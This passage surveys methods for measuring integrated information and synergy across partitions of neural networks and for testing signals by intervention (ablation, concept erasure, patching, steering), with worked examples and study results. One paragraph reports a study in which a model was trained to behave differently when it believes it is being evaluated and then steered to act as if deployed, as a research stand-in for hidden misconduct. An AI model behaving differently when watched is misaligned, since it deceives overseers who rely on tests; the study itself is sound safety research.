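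The number of cuts grows quickly with the number of units. Sixteen units have 32,767 cuts, of which 6,435 are balanced, and thirty-two units have about 2.1 billion, of which about 300 million are balanced. Mediano and colleagues say that the computation needed to search the balanced cuts is proportional to n², but this is an underestimate, because the number of balanced cuts is half the number of ways to choose n/2 units from n, which grows almost as fast as 2ⁿ.

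### The minimum-information partition

Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness, has a rule for choosing among the cuts. The theory identifies consciousness with Φ, the information that a system has as a whole beyond what its parts have separately. A system made of two unconnected halves should have a Φ of zero, however strongly connected each half is internally, so the theory evaluates Φ at the minimum-information partition, the cut across which the parts are most weakly integrated. Whether Φ has anything to do with consciousness is controversial, but the rule can be used without settling that.

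Taking the smallest value over all cuts has a flaw, which is that it tends to cut off a single unit. A single on-off unit can share at most 1 bit with the other seven, whereas two halves of four can share up to 4 bits. The effect appears even in a system with no weak link. Suppose eight Gaussian units each have variance 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.2. The Gaussian formula gives these values in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits):

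| Sizes of the parts | Number of cuts | Mutual information | Entropy of the smaller part | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 0.068 | 1.42 | 0.048 |
| 2 and 6 | 28 | 0.112 | 2.82 | 0.040 |
| 3 and 5 | 56 | 0.136 | 4.20 | 0.032 |
| 4 and 4 | 35 | 0.144 | 5.58 | 0.026 |

The usual remedy is to normalise. Balduzzi and Tononi divided the information across each cut by the entropy of the smaller part, chose the cut with the lowest ratio, and reported the unnormalised value at that cut. In this example, the rule selects a balanced cut instead of one that isolates a single unit. But all the units here are interchangeable, so the rule has only replaced a bias towards uneven cuts with a bias towards even ones. It also makes the result depend on scale again. Recording the same activations in a measurement unit ten times as large would divide each number by ten, make every entropy in the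 table negative, and leave the ratios meaningless.

Normalisation also makes the result unstable. Suppose one cut severs two connections and loses 0.40 bits, and another severs six and loses 1.22. The losses per connection are 0.200 and 0.203, so the rule selects the first cut and reports 0.40. If a slight change to the network lowers the second loss to 1.19, its loss per connection falls to 0.198. The rule then selects the second cut and reports 1.19, although neither cut's loss has changed by more than 3%. The result jumps because the rule selects a cut by its loss per connection but reports its total loss. Using the same quantity for both would avoid the jump, because the smallest of several continuously varying numbers also varies continuously.

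He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, studied these jumps in IIT's own measure, which selects the partition by the loss per severed connection. They found 849 jumps while varying 400 small random networks, and 99% of the jumps changed the measure by 25% to 100%. In one network of four units, an arbitrarily small drop in one unit's reliability lowered the value from 1.13 to 0.33 bits.

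A claim can therefore be true by a wide margin and still be hard to verify. Near one such jump, integrated information stayed about 0.39 bits above a claimed minimum of 0.5 bits, but the number of trials needed to establish the claim grew with the inverse square of the distance to the jump. Accurate models of a network don't solve the problem either. Surrogate networks fitted by He and colleagues predicted the original's transitions almost perfectly, yet 1% of the fits gave values of the measure that were wrong by more than 20%. One-sided claims were more reliable. At a tie between cuts where direct estimates were wrong by 0.80 bits, a lower bound of 0.31 bits held in every dataset, on both sides of the jump.

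Allowing only balanced cuts makes normalisation unnecessary, since the parts always have the same number of units. But if a layer consists of a group of three units and an independent group of five, every balanced cut splits the group of five, so the minimum over balanced cuts may be well above zero even though a cut between the two groups would give zero.

### Six measures on the same networks

Published measures of integrated information differ in how they quantify what a cut loses, and often in which cuts they allow too. Mediano and colleagues separated these two differences. They computed six measures on simulated networks of up to eight nodes. Wherever a measure needed a minimum, they took it over balanced cuts without normalising. The oldest of the six compares how well the whole and the parts predict the future:

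φ = I(whole now; whole next) − Σ I(part now; same part next)

The networks were linear, with Gaussian noise, so that formulas gave nearly every quantity exactly.

No two measures agreed in every analysis. In a network of two nodes, Mediano and colleagues increased the correlation between the noise entering each node, which makes the nodes more alike without making them interact more. The whole-minus-sum measure above fell below zero because it subtracts the information the nodes share once for each node. Another measure, stochastic interaction, grew without limit. A third, based on information geometry, didn't change. The remaining three fell to zero, which is what Mediano and colleagues wanted from a measure of parts that are distinct but connected.

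The ranking of networks was more consistent, but it still depended on the overall coupling strength. When coupling was strong, a one-way ring of eight nodes ranked first on most measures. When it was weaker, two networks that earlier researchers had optimised for the whole-minus-sum measure ranked above the ring on that measure. The whole-minus-sum measure was erratic throughout, and Mediano and colleagues found it even more erratic when they minimised over all cuts instead of only the balanced ones.

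### Searching larger networks

A layer of a hundred units can be cut in two in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways, which is too many to try, but the cut with the least mutual information can be found without trying them all. *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss* (2017) shows that mutual information across a cut is submodular, meaning that adding a unit to a part raises the value by no more than adding it to a smaller part contained in that one. Queyranne's algorithm finds the exact minimum of any symmetric submodular function with a number of evaluations proportional to n³, where n is the number of units. For a hundred units, this is on the order of a million evaluations.

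Other measures lack this property, so the algorithm isn't guaranteed to find their minimum. *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory* (2017) tested it on stochastic interaction and the geometric measure, and it worked almost perfectly for both. Normalisation is a more serious obstacle. Mediano and colleagues point out that the exact method doesn't apply to normalised quantities. It finds the partition with the lowest unnormalised value, which tends to cut off single units.

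Mediano and colleagues describe a different approach by Toker and Sommer, who used standard community-detection methods for graphs to propose a few promising partitions, then computed integrated information only for those. This made networks with hundreds of nodes manageable, but the result can be no better than the proposed partitions allow. The current version of the theory, IIT 4.0, is harder to scale. *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (2026) gives the computational complexity of IIT 4.0's search as order n!, because the search considers partitions into any number of parts and the direction in which each cut acts.

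### The same activity in rotated coordinates

All of these searches compare different ways of grouping the same units. But a layer's activations are a point in a space, and the units are only one set of axes for describing that point.

Let x and y be independent Gaussian coordinates with variances 4 and 1. They share no information. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives

u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2

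Each new coordinate has variance (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, and their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. The correlation is therefore 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, and for two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ

I(u:v) = −½ ln(1 − ρ²) = −½ ln 0.64 = 0.223 nats

The rotation moved the boundary between the parts but left the activity itself unchanged. The joint entropy is the same, and a linear probe would score as well as before, since its weights can rotate with the axes. A rotation of 22.5 degrees would have given 0.124 nats, so a researcher can obtain any value from 0 to 0.223 nats by choosing the angle.

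Dividing a layer by unit index can create a signal. If a network represents two unrelated quantities along directions diagonal to the unit axes, its units will appear coupled.

Taking the minimum over every rotation as well as every grouping keeps the choice of axes from inflating the result, but it also makes the result zero for every Gaussian system. Rotating Gaussian variables onto their principal components makes them uncorrelated, and uncorrelated Gaussian variables are independent. Activations that aren't Gaussian can remain dependent after this rotation, but a researcher who used the Gaussian formula would still get zero, because the formula uses only variances and covariances. The statistic therefore gives no information about any network unless the permitted partitions are limited, and there has to be a reason for the limits.

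Tegmark (2014), in *Consciousness as a State of Matter*, raises the same difficulty for physics as a whole. The mathematics of quantum theory allows many equally valid ways to divide the world into subsystems, and he asks why observers perceive the one that corresponds to objects in ordinary space. He looks for the answer in additional principles, such as a system's independence from its surroundings.

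### What can justify a division

The reason for dividing a neural network into particular parts usually has to come from outside information theory. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, write that the choice of parts is "not given by the theory". In a language model, a part could be a neuron, an attention head, an expert or a layer. Riedl and Rosas recommend choosing the parts on theoretical grounds and then repeating the analysis with at least one alternative.

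Some boundaries between parts come from the network's architecture and don't change if the units are renumbered. For example, each attention head has its own weights that determine which earlier positions it draws on and what it takes from them, and each layer finishes its computation before the next begins.

Individual units within a layer have a special status if the network operates on each one separately. For example, many networks apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, to each unit. ReLU turns the activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the axes are first rotated 45 degrees clockwise, the activations become (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Applying ReLU along the rotated axes therefore changes what the network computes, so the original axes are part of the mechanism. Researchers call such axes privileged coordinates.

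Other places in a network have no such axes. In a transformer, layers communicate through a shared vector, the residual stream, which they read by multiplying it by a matrix W. If R is a rotation, replacing h by Rh and W by WR⁻¹ gives the same result, because WR⁻¹Rh = Wh. Apart from complications such as normalisation steps, the residual stream could therefore be rotated, with the weights adjusted to match, without changing what the network computes, so there is little reason to split it into its first and second halves. Training can still favour some coordinates over others, but this needs to be tested in the particular model.

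Researchers can also use the data to choose a division, for example by clustering units according to how strongly their activations correlate, then computing mutual information between the clusters. The clustering and the measurement have to use separate examples, because choosing the cut with the lowest mutual information in a sample and reporting the value from that same sample partly selects for noise.

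A good division doesn't help if the recording leaves out units. He and colleagues considered a system of four units in which an experimenter records only three, one step at a time. Systems whose integrated information differed by as much as 1.13 bits produced identical data. The largest possible value for such a system is 1.21 bits, but any valid 95% confidence interval had to be at least 1.02 bits wide on average, however many observations the experimenter collected.

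### A sweep over partitions

To test whether a published signal depends on how the network was split, the researcher lists the permitted splits before seeing any results. For eight units, with no reason to prefer any particular split, the list could be all 35 ways to divide them into two groups of four. For a larger layer, it could be a few thousand splits drawn at random, plus any based on the architecture. The researcher computes the signal for every split on the list and reports the whole distribution, marking where the published split falls. If the published split gives the highest of the 35 values, a split chosen at random would have done as well only one time in 35.

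The researcher then compares the values with a null distribution, which shows what the procedure yields when the parts are unrelated. If the examples are independent, the researcher can build it by shuffling the records of part B while leaving part A in order. This removes the link between the parts but preserves each part's own statistics. In a time series, shuffling single time steps would also destroy a part's dependence on its own past. Riedl and Rosas recommend shuffling whole blocks of time instead.

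Each cut needs its own null because the error in an estimate depends on the sizes of the parts. Mutual information estimated by counting how often each combination of states occurs is too high on average. For independent parts with a and b possible states and N examples, the excess is roughly

(a − 1)(b − 1) / 2N nats

With eight on-off units and 1,000 examples, this sampling bias is 15 × 15/2,000 = 0.113 nats for two halves of four, but 1 × 127/2,000 = 0.064 nats for a single unit against the other seven. Finite data therefore also biases a search for the minimum toward cuts that isolate a single unit. If the published figure is a minimum over cuts, each shuffled dataset must go through the same search.

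Some signals are used to separate two groups of systems, such as agents with and without a survival goal. The sweep then gives one AUC for each of the 35 cuts. To build the null distribution, the researcher repeatedly permutes the group labels, recomputes all 35 AUCs and keeps the highest, since a researcher free to choose the cut could have reported that one. This tests whether the signal separates the groups. Testing whether it measures dependence between the parts requires shuffling one part against the other. If one group of agents behaved more randomly, the entropy of a single part would pass the first test and fail the second.

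### A synergistic core in language models

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, computed statistics of this family in current language models and then tested them by intervention. They measured synergy, which is information that two sources provide only in combination. For example, suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent fair coin flips and Y records whether they differ. Neither flip alone provides any information about Y, but together they determine it, so all of the information is synergistic. Redundancy is information that either source provides by itself.

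For two sources and a target, ordinary mutual information gives only three equations for four unknowns: the redundancy, the synergy and the unique contribution of each source. Researchers therefore have to add a definition, and different definitions give different results. If Y is 1 only when both coins are 1, the coins together carry 0.811 bits about Y and each alone carries 0.311. A common rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual values, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. For the same example, Riedl and Rosas get 0.311 bits of synergy, using a definition based on what somebody could disclose about Y without revealing anything about either coin.

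Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues treated each attention head as one part. They had models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families write 100-token responses to prompts for tasks ranging from correcting grammar to inventing a sport for Mars, and recorded the length of every head's output vector at each token. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much synergy and redundancy persisted from one token to the next. They averaged each measure over all pairs that included a given head, ranked the heads by each average, and subtracted one rank from the other. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, which sends each token to a few specialised subnetworks called experts, they treated each expert as one part instead.

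In every model, the middle layers were the most synergistic, and the early and late layers were mostly redundant. In Pythia-1B, which has public checkpoints, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, which is good evidence that the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

This design avoids some of the trouble with partitions. Heads are a natural unit, and using every pair avoids the need to choose a single cut. Rotating the coordinates inside a head also doesn't change the length of its output. But analyzing pairs can miss synergy that appears only among three or more heads, and a full decomposition is intractable for six or more variables. The method also ranks the heads, so some would rank as the most synergistic even if none had much synergy. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report no comparison with shuffled data, which would show how much synergy the method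 finds among unrelated heads.

Riedl and Rosas cite the agreement between heads and experts as evidence that the finding holds at different granularities. (Rosas also co-authored the original study.) This evidence is weaker than it sounds because each model was analysed at only one granularity. It is also unclear which definition of redundancy the study used. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give a formula that takes the smaller contribution separately for each value of the target, but Riedl and Rosas describe the study as using the simpler rule above.

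The interventions suggest that the ranking identifies important heads. Switching off heads from most to least synergistic changed the models' predictions more than switching them off in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads reduced accuracy on a mathematics benchmark the most, followed by a random quarter and then the redundant heads. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also trained only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. With reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half gave better results than training a random half or the redundant half, over five runs of each. With supervised training, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

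Depth is an alternative explanation for all of these results. The synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, whereas the random heads come from all layers. If middle layers matter more for reasons unrelated to synergy, any score that peaks in the middle would pick out important heads. Comparing high-ranked and low-ranked heads within the same layers would separate the two explanations, but the study doesn't report this comparison.

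### Integrated information in language models

Attempts to apply IIT itself to language models have had to change either the system or the measure. Li (2025), in *Can "consciousness" be observed from large language model (LLM) internal states?*, applied versions 3.0 and 4.0 of the theory to sequences of representations that models produced on theory-of-mind tests, which ask what another person believes. According to an automated summary of the paper, the analysis found no significant indicators of consciousness. *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs* (2026) calls Φ impractical for large systems because the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of units. It substitutes a quantity that takes less computation and is calculated for each output token. This quantity measures a system's power to cause effects without a search for a partition, but it doesn't measure whether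 that power is integrated.

Researchers must also choose what to count as the system, because two systems can behave identically and have very different amounts of integrated information. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes a network of four units that scores 391.25 on IIT's scale, while a computer of 117 units that reproduces its output exactly scores less than 6. A proof by He and colleagues is more general. For any recurrent network and any chosen delay, some feed-forward network has the same input-output behaviour at that delay and zero integrated information. Records of that behaviour therefore cannot show how integrated the system is.

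## Does changing the signal inside the model change what the model does?

Suppose a small network judges whether film reviews are favourable, and half of them are. Its last layer has two units, each always 1 or −1. The first unit matches the true verdict on every review. The second matches it on 90% of reviews, and the network answers "favourable" whenever the second unit is positive. A probe that reads the first unit is therefore always right, and it agrees with the network's answer on 90% of reviews. But setting the first unit to zero doesn't change any of the network's answers. Setting the second to zero makes every answer the same, and the network's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%.

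The probe reads information that is present in the network but has no influence on its answers. Testing the probe on more reviews of the same kind wouldn't reveal this, because the two units would stay correlated. An intervention breaks the correlation by changing one unit and leaving the other alone.

Interventions can test whether a signal is necessary (the behaviour fails without it), sufficient (supplying it produces the behaviour), or located where a researcher claims.

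| Intervention | What the researcher does | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Removes the activations' component along one direction | That direction is necessary |
| Erasure | Removes what any linear probe could learn about a property | The linearly readable information is necessary |
| Activation patching | Copies activations from one run into another | The copied part is sufficient or necessary, depending on which run receives the copy |
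| Steering | Adds a chosen direction | More of the signal is sufficient to change the behaviour |
| Interchange intervention | Swaps one part of the activations and compares the output with an algorithm's prediction | A particular variable sits in that part and does a particular job |

### Ablating one direction

Let w be a probe's weight vector and ‖w‖² = w·w its squared length. Ablating the direction w means replacing each activation vector h with

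h′ = h − (w·h)w/‖w‖²

If w = (3, 4) and h = (2, 1), then w·h = 10 and ‖w‖² = 25, so h′ = (2, 1) − 0.4 × (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6). Then w·h′ = 0, as it is for every input, so the probe always returns the constant b. Components at right angles to w don't change. Multiplying the subtracted term by a number α between 0 and 1 removes only part of the signal.

If the behaviour survives when the component along a direction is set to 0, the network doesn't need that direction at that layer. It may still need the property, because it could also store the property in another direction, as the film-review network does. If the behaviour fails, the cause may be that 0 is an unnatural value for the component. A component that normally lies between 4 and 6 never equals 0, so researchers often set it to its average instead.

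### Erasing everything a linear probe can read

After a researcher ablates the first unit of the film-review network, a new probe can still read the verdict from the second unit with 90% accuracy. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, dealt with such leftovers by repeating the procedure. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier, removes the directions it uses, trains another on what remains, and continues until no new classifier beats guessing the most common label. If Pᵢ is the matrix that removes the directions found in round i, the final activation is

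h′ = Pₘ … P₁P₀h

In the film-review network, the first round removes the first unit, the second round removes the second, and accuracy falls to 50%. Ablation and erasure give different results, and both are correct, because the network doesn't need the direction that the probe found but does need information about the verdict.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word vectors to remove gender associations, and a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, and the later layers of a language model are also nonlinear.

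In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this method to test whether BERT uses a grammatical property to predict words. They erased the property from BERT's final activations and measured how well it still predicted them. Before erasure, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly, which was easy because they were visible in the input. The table gives percentages.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Words correct after erasure | After removing as many random directions | After erasure, with the property supplied again |
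|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 (11.4) | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5 (13.2) | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 (31.8) | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 (58.5) | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

The results are clearest for parts of speech, where erasure hurt word prediction far more than removing the same number of random directions did. Phrase boundaries are a real counterpart of the film-review network's first unit, because probes could read them well, yet erasing them didn't hurt word prediction at all. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not at the end, so the result applies only to the layer they changed.

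For the last column, Elazar and colleagues attached a learned vector encoding the property's value and retrained the word-prediction layer. If this repairs the damage, the loss of that one property can account for the damage. The repair was incomplete for dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical relation to another word. Erasure had removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random ones was nearly as harmful. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, both kinds of removal left an accuracy of 4.67%. They count dependency labels among the properties that BERT relies on, but the comparison with random directions gives little support for this.

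### Making the smallest possible edit

Removing hundreds of dimensions also destroys other information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing a single direction, the difference between the class means, removed gender information about as well as many rounds of iterative projection and changed the rest of the space less.

*LEACE* (2023) explains why the means matter. It proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same mean activation. "Beat" here refers to convex losses, the family of error measures that linear probes usually minimise in training. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear edit that equalises the means while moving the activations as little as possible on average. For two classes, let δ be the difference between their means, μ the overall mean, Σ the covariance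 matrix of the activations and a = Σ⁻¹δ. The formula then becomes

h′ = h − [a·(h − μ) / (a·δ)] δ

The edit measures each activation along a but subtracts along δ. If the activations have mean zero and equal variance in every direction, then a = δ and the edit reduces to ordinary ablation of δ. *MidSteer* (2026) proves the corresponding result for steering methods that delete a concept.

In the film-review network, the class means are (1, 0.8) and (−1, −0.8), so δ = (2, 1.6). The covariance between the units is 0.8, which gives a = (2, 0) and

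h′ = (0, h₂ − 0.8h₁)

The second unit becomes ±0.2 when the units agreed and ±1.8 when they disagreed, and it averages zero in both classes. But its sign never changes, so the network gives exactly the same answers. The unit's new values rank favourable reviews above unfavourable ones with an AUC of 0.81. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the general point that a linear score can have an informative AUC even when the class means are equal. An unchanged output after this kind of erasure is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use a property.

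The erasure method can also change the layers at which a property seems to matter. *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, one layer at a time. Iterative projection removed 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6. The LEACE method removed 17 dimensions, had little effect before layer 8, and had its largest effect at layer 11.

Because its edits are small, LEACE can erase a property at every layer in turn. The study did this for parts of speech in seven language models and measured prediction error in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. LLaMA-7B's error rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while removing an equally large random subspace left it at 0.69. An older, less precise eraser raised it to 3.24, so a study using that eraser alone would have overestimated the importance of parts of speech. Even the LEACE figures may include some general damage, because losing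 grammatical categories alone shouldn't make a model worse than a predictor that ignores context and uses only token frequencies. Pythia-6.9B's error rose to 3.57, compared with 2.66 for such a predictor.

### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching uses two inputs that differ in the property, such as "The key" and "The keys". The researcher runs the model on both, copies part of the activations from one run into the other, and lets the later layers continue. If y is an output score, such as the model's preference for "are" over "is", the share of the difference that the copy transfers is

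effect = (y_patched − y_recipient) / (y_donor − y_recipient)

If y is −2 for "The key" and 3 for "The keys", and patching raises the first to 2, the effect is 4/5. The copied part is then sufficient to carry most of the difference, given everything else in the recipient run. Copying in the other direction, from "The key" into "The keys", tests whether that part is necessary for predicting "are". The two tests can give different results. For example, if two layers hold backup copies, changing either one alone may have no effect.

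Repeating the procedure across layers and word positions shows where the information matters. But the copied part has to be narrow. Patching a whole layer at every position transfers the entire computation, so it works even if the researcher has not correctly identified any direction within the layer.

### Steering

Steering adds the same vector to the activations whatever the input is:

h′ = h + βv

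The direction v is often the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of examples, and β sets the strength of the intervention. If the behaviour appears when β increases, increasing the signal is sufficient to produce it under those conditions.

Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, applied this to safety testing, where a model may behave differently if it recognises the test. They trained a 49-billion-parameter model to write type hints, optional labels in Python code, when it judged that it was being evaluated. The training also taught the model that a particular cue always signals an evaluation. Adding a steering vector made the model write code as it would in deployment, even with the cue present. The researchers had computed the vector from the model before this training, so they couldn't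 have fitted it to the new behaviour. But type hints are a harmless stand-in for misconduct, and the researchers had installed the behaviour themselves, so the experiment is weaker evidence that steering would expose misconduct a model had learned to hide by itself.

A direction can be necessary without being sufficient in this sense. When Zhang and colleagues removed the direction that separates text from images at layer 8 of Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on questions about coloured objects fell by 75.7 percentage points, while accuracy on a logic task rose by 2.0. Strengthening the same direction at the same layer, by adding to it or multiplying it, changed no score by more than 1.2 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model may already use the signal as fully as it can.

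### Interchange interventions with a learned alignment

A signal can be both necessary and sufficient and still not represent what a researcher thinks it does. Causal abstraction, developed by Geiger and colleagues, tests a more specific claim by comparing the network with an explicit algorithm. Suppose the claim is that a network adds three numbers by first computing S = a + b and then adding c. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 7, then copies the part of the activations that supposedly holds S from the second run into the first. If the claim is right, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. If that part actually holds b + c, the output should be 1 + 12 = 13, and if it holds nothing relevant, the output should stay at 6.

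S may not occupy particular units, so the researcher can learn where it is. Let R be a rotation of the activation space and let k be the number of rotated coordinates that should hold S. The intervention is

h′ = R⁻¹[first k coordinates of Rh_donor, remaining coordinates of Rh_recipient]

Training adjusts R, with the network's weights fixed, so that the outputs after swapping match the algorithm's predictions. The researcher then measures how often they match on new pairs of inputs. A high score supports the claim that the signal is in the chosen subspace and that the network uses it, because swapping that subspace has to produce the right outputs for many combinations of inputs. But fitting R can also find an illusory subspace, which produces the right outputs by activating a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

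### Controls

Almost any change to a network can make it perform worse, so a fall in accuracy means little without a comparable change to measure it against. Researchers usually compare against random directions, but removing one does almost nothing in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where a random direction contains on average 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length. In Chameleon-7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the text-image direction at layer 5 contains about five times as much of the variation as a random one. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a stricter control on the first eight layers, scaling each random change to match the size of the real one at every token. The real direction damaged navigation by 15.2 points more than it damaged Boolean logic. For the 20 random directions, this difference averaged −1.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.6.

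The random control in *LEACE* was less strict. It matched the number of dimensions, but 17 random dimensions out of 4,096 contain on average only 0.4% of a vector's squared length. Features that look interpretable also need to be compared with random controls. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions are kept close to their random starting values score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

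Interventions that seem to repair a model also need to be compared with random directions. In one run, removing the text-image direction at layer 5 of Chameleon-7B lowered navigation accuracy from 47.2% to 34.0%, and adding some of it back at layer 6 raised accuracy to 42.0%, a recovery of 8.0 points. But 22 random directions of the same size recovered 6.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6.8, so the recovery doesn't show that the text-image direction carries the missing information. Zhang and colleagues therefore base their claim about this direction on the removal experiments.

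The researcher also needs an unrelated property or task that the intervention should leave intact, and a measure of general damage. One unrelated task may not be enough. In the same study, an intervention on another model, BAGEL, affected navigation much more than Boolean logic, but at the same strength it lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 53.6 points and on a separate test of logical reasoning by 25.2 points.

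A dose-response curve shows how the effect grows with the strength of the intervention. In Chameleon-7B, removing more of the direction from the first eight layers steadily lowered navigation accuracy, which had fallen by 24.8 points at α = 0.6 and changed by at most 5 more points up to full removal. In Liquid, the selective effect across a block of seven layers jumped from 5.6 points at α = 0.50 to 40.0 at α = 0.55, and full removal damaged every task. A test at a single strength would miss this jump, and a researcher who tried many strengths could report only the best one. The last control is therefore to choose the direction, layer and strength on one set of examples and measure the effect on another. Zhang and colleagues repeated their choice of strength this way for several models, and in one of them, Janus-Pro, the effect was still 9.6 points on new examples.

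### A readable direction that matters in one model and not in another

Zhang and colleagues measure selectivity as the change in accuracy on a control task minus the change on a spatial task. For Chameleon-7B, the 5.6-point rise in logic and 27.6-point fall in navigation described earlier give a selective effect of 33.2 points, which is larger than the change on either task. In BAGEL's image-understanding pathway, the same kind of intervention gave −7.3 points, meaning accuracy fell more on the control task, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

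| | Chameleon-7B | BAGEL, understanding pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Layers changed | 5 | 21 to 27 |
| Accuracy of a probe along the direction | 100% at layer 5 | 72.9% at layer 27 |
| Probe compared with random directions | At most 1.0 standard deviation better | 2.65 standard deviations better |
| Share of the direction removed (α) | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Selective effect | +33.2 points | −7.3 points |

The probe results alone would be misleading about which directions affect what the model does. These probes tell navigation questions from Boolean ones, which is easy because the two kinds of question use different words. A perfect score in Chameleon-7B therefore hardly distinguishes the direction from a random one, while BAGEL's lower score differs more clearly from the scores of random directions. The mismatch is more extreme in Qwen3-VL-8B, where the direction with the 75.7-point effect separates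 the two kinds of question with only 54.0% accuracy, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions.

The two interventions differ in strength and in the number of layers, so the table isn't a controlled comparison of the models. Strength is unlikely to explain BAGEL's null result by itself, since another run at α = 0.5 gave −10.9 points, also without a significant effect. Removing half of the corresponding direction in BAGEL's image-generation pathway had a selective effect of 16.8 points, so the model does have a usable direction. The understanding pathway may mix spatial information with other information, since removing its 16 main directions lowered control accuracy by 32.3 points, more than the 19.7-point drop in spatial accuracy.

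The size of the navigation effect is harder to interpret than its selectivity. The task asks whether a series of moves leads back to the start, so guessing yes or no would be right about half the time. Both models scored below that even before the intervention, and their accuracy then fell from 42.0% to 14.4% for Chameleon-7B and from 41.6% to 0% for Emu3. A model that had lost only its spatial information could still guess and score higher, so part of the fall must have another cause, such as answers in the wrong format. The interventions selectively disrupted performance on spatial questions, but accuracy alone doesn't show that they did so by removing spatial knowledge.

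### Changing two components separately

Interventions can also compare two parts of the same representation. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Sign Code*, split every activation in an image classifier into its sign and its magnitude:

h = S × M, where S is 1 or −1 and M = |h|

They then disrupted the signs and the magnitudes separately. First, they flipped the signs of randomly chosen units, kept the magnitudes, and let the changes pass through the later layers. Flipping 20% of the signs reduced accuracy to about 10%, which is chance, in both types of network they tested. Next, they ran the network normally and stored every sign, then replaced the magnitudes with random numbers while forcing each layer to keep its stored signs. With every magnitude replaced, ResNet-18 still classified 93–95% of images correctly. Simpler feed-forward networks lost 32 to 36 percentage points of accuracy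 with three of the four activation functions and about 2 points with the fourth, tanh.

The size of the initial change probably doesn't explain the different outcomes. If a layer's magnitudes had the same distribution as their random replacements, the mean squared change per unit would be 0.80 for flipping a fifth of the signs and 0.73 for replacing every magnitude.

A more important difference is that the second intervention restores the correct signs at every layer, while the first restores none. Göring and colleagues made this choice because changing magnitudes in one layer can change signs in the next. For example, a unit that computes h₁ − h₂ is positive when h = (3, 1) but negative when h = (0.5, 1), although both entries of h are positive in each case. The stored signs were therefore computed using the correct magnitudes. In large enough networks, a simple nearest-neighbour classifier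 that uses only the signs of the last hidden layer also matches the full network's accuracy. The second intervention thus gives later layers much of the answer. It shows that the final decision needs little beyond the signs, but not that the network could have found those signs without using magnitudes.

### Estimated effects and measured ones

Intervening on thousands of features takes a lot of computation, so researchers often estimate each feature's importance with an attribution method, which divides a prediction among the features that contributed to it. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared such estimates with the measured effects of interventions. They trained probes to read the sentiment of film reviews from the features of a sparse autoencoder on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million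 parameters. They then ablated or steered individual features and measured the change in the model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful".

Three attribution methods applied to a small nonlinear probe agreed fairly well about which of 116 features mattered, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. But their correlations with the size of the measured steering effects were only 0.20 to 0.28, and none significantly predicted the direction of the effect. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right, because they share assumptions and explain the same probe, so they can share its errors.

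Xie and Al-Moubayed also made edits with a known effect on sentiment. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, attribution scores identified the features that changed with an AUC of 0.792. When they deleted the one emotional word from a sentence, the AUC was 0.520, barely above chance.

Some of the mismatch arises because the attribution scores explain the output of a probe, while the interventions measure the output of GPT-2. A feature can matter greatly to the probe and not at all to the model, like the first unit in the film-review network. The measured effects are also imperfect, since the preference for "wonderful" over "awful" moved in the expected direction for only 70% of the insertions and 77% of the deletions. A better readout might show closer agreement, but a researcher would still have to intervene on the model to find out.

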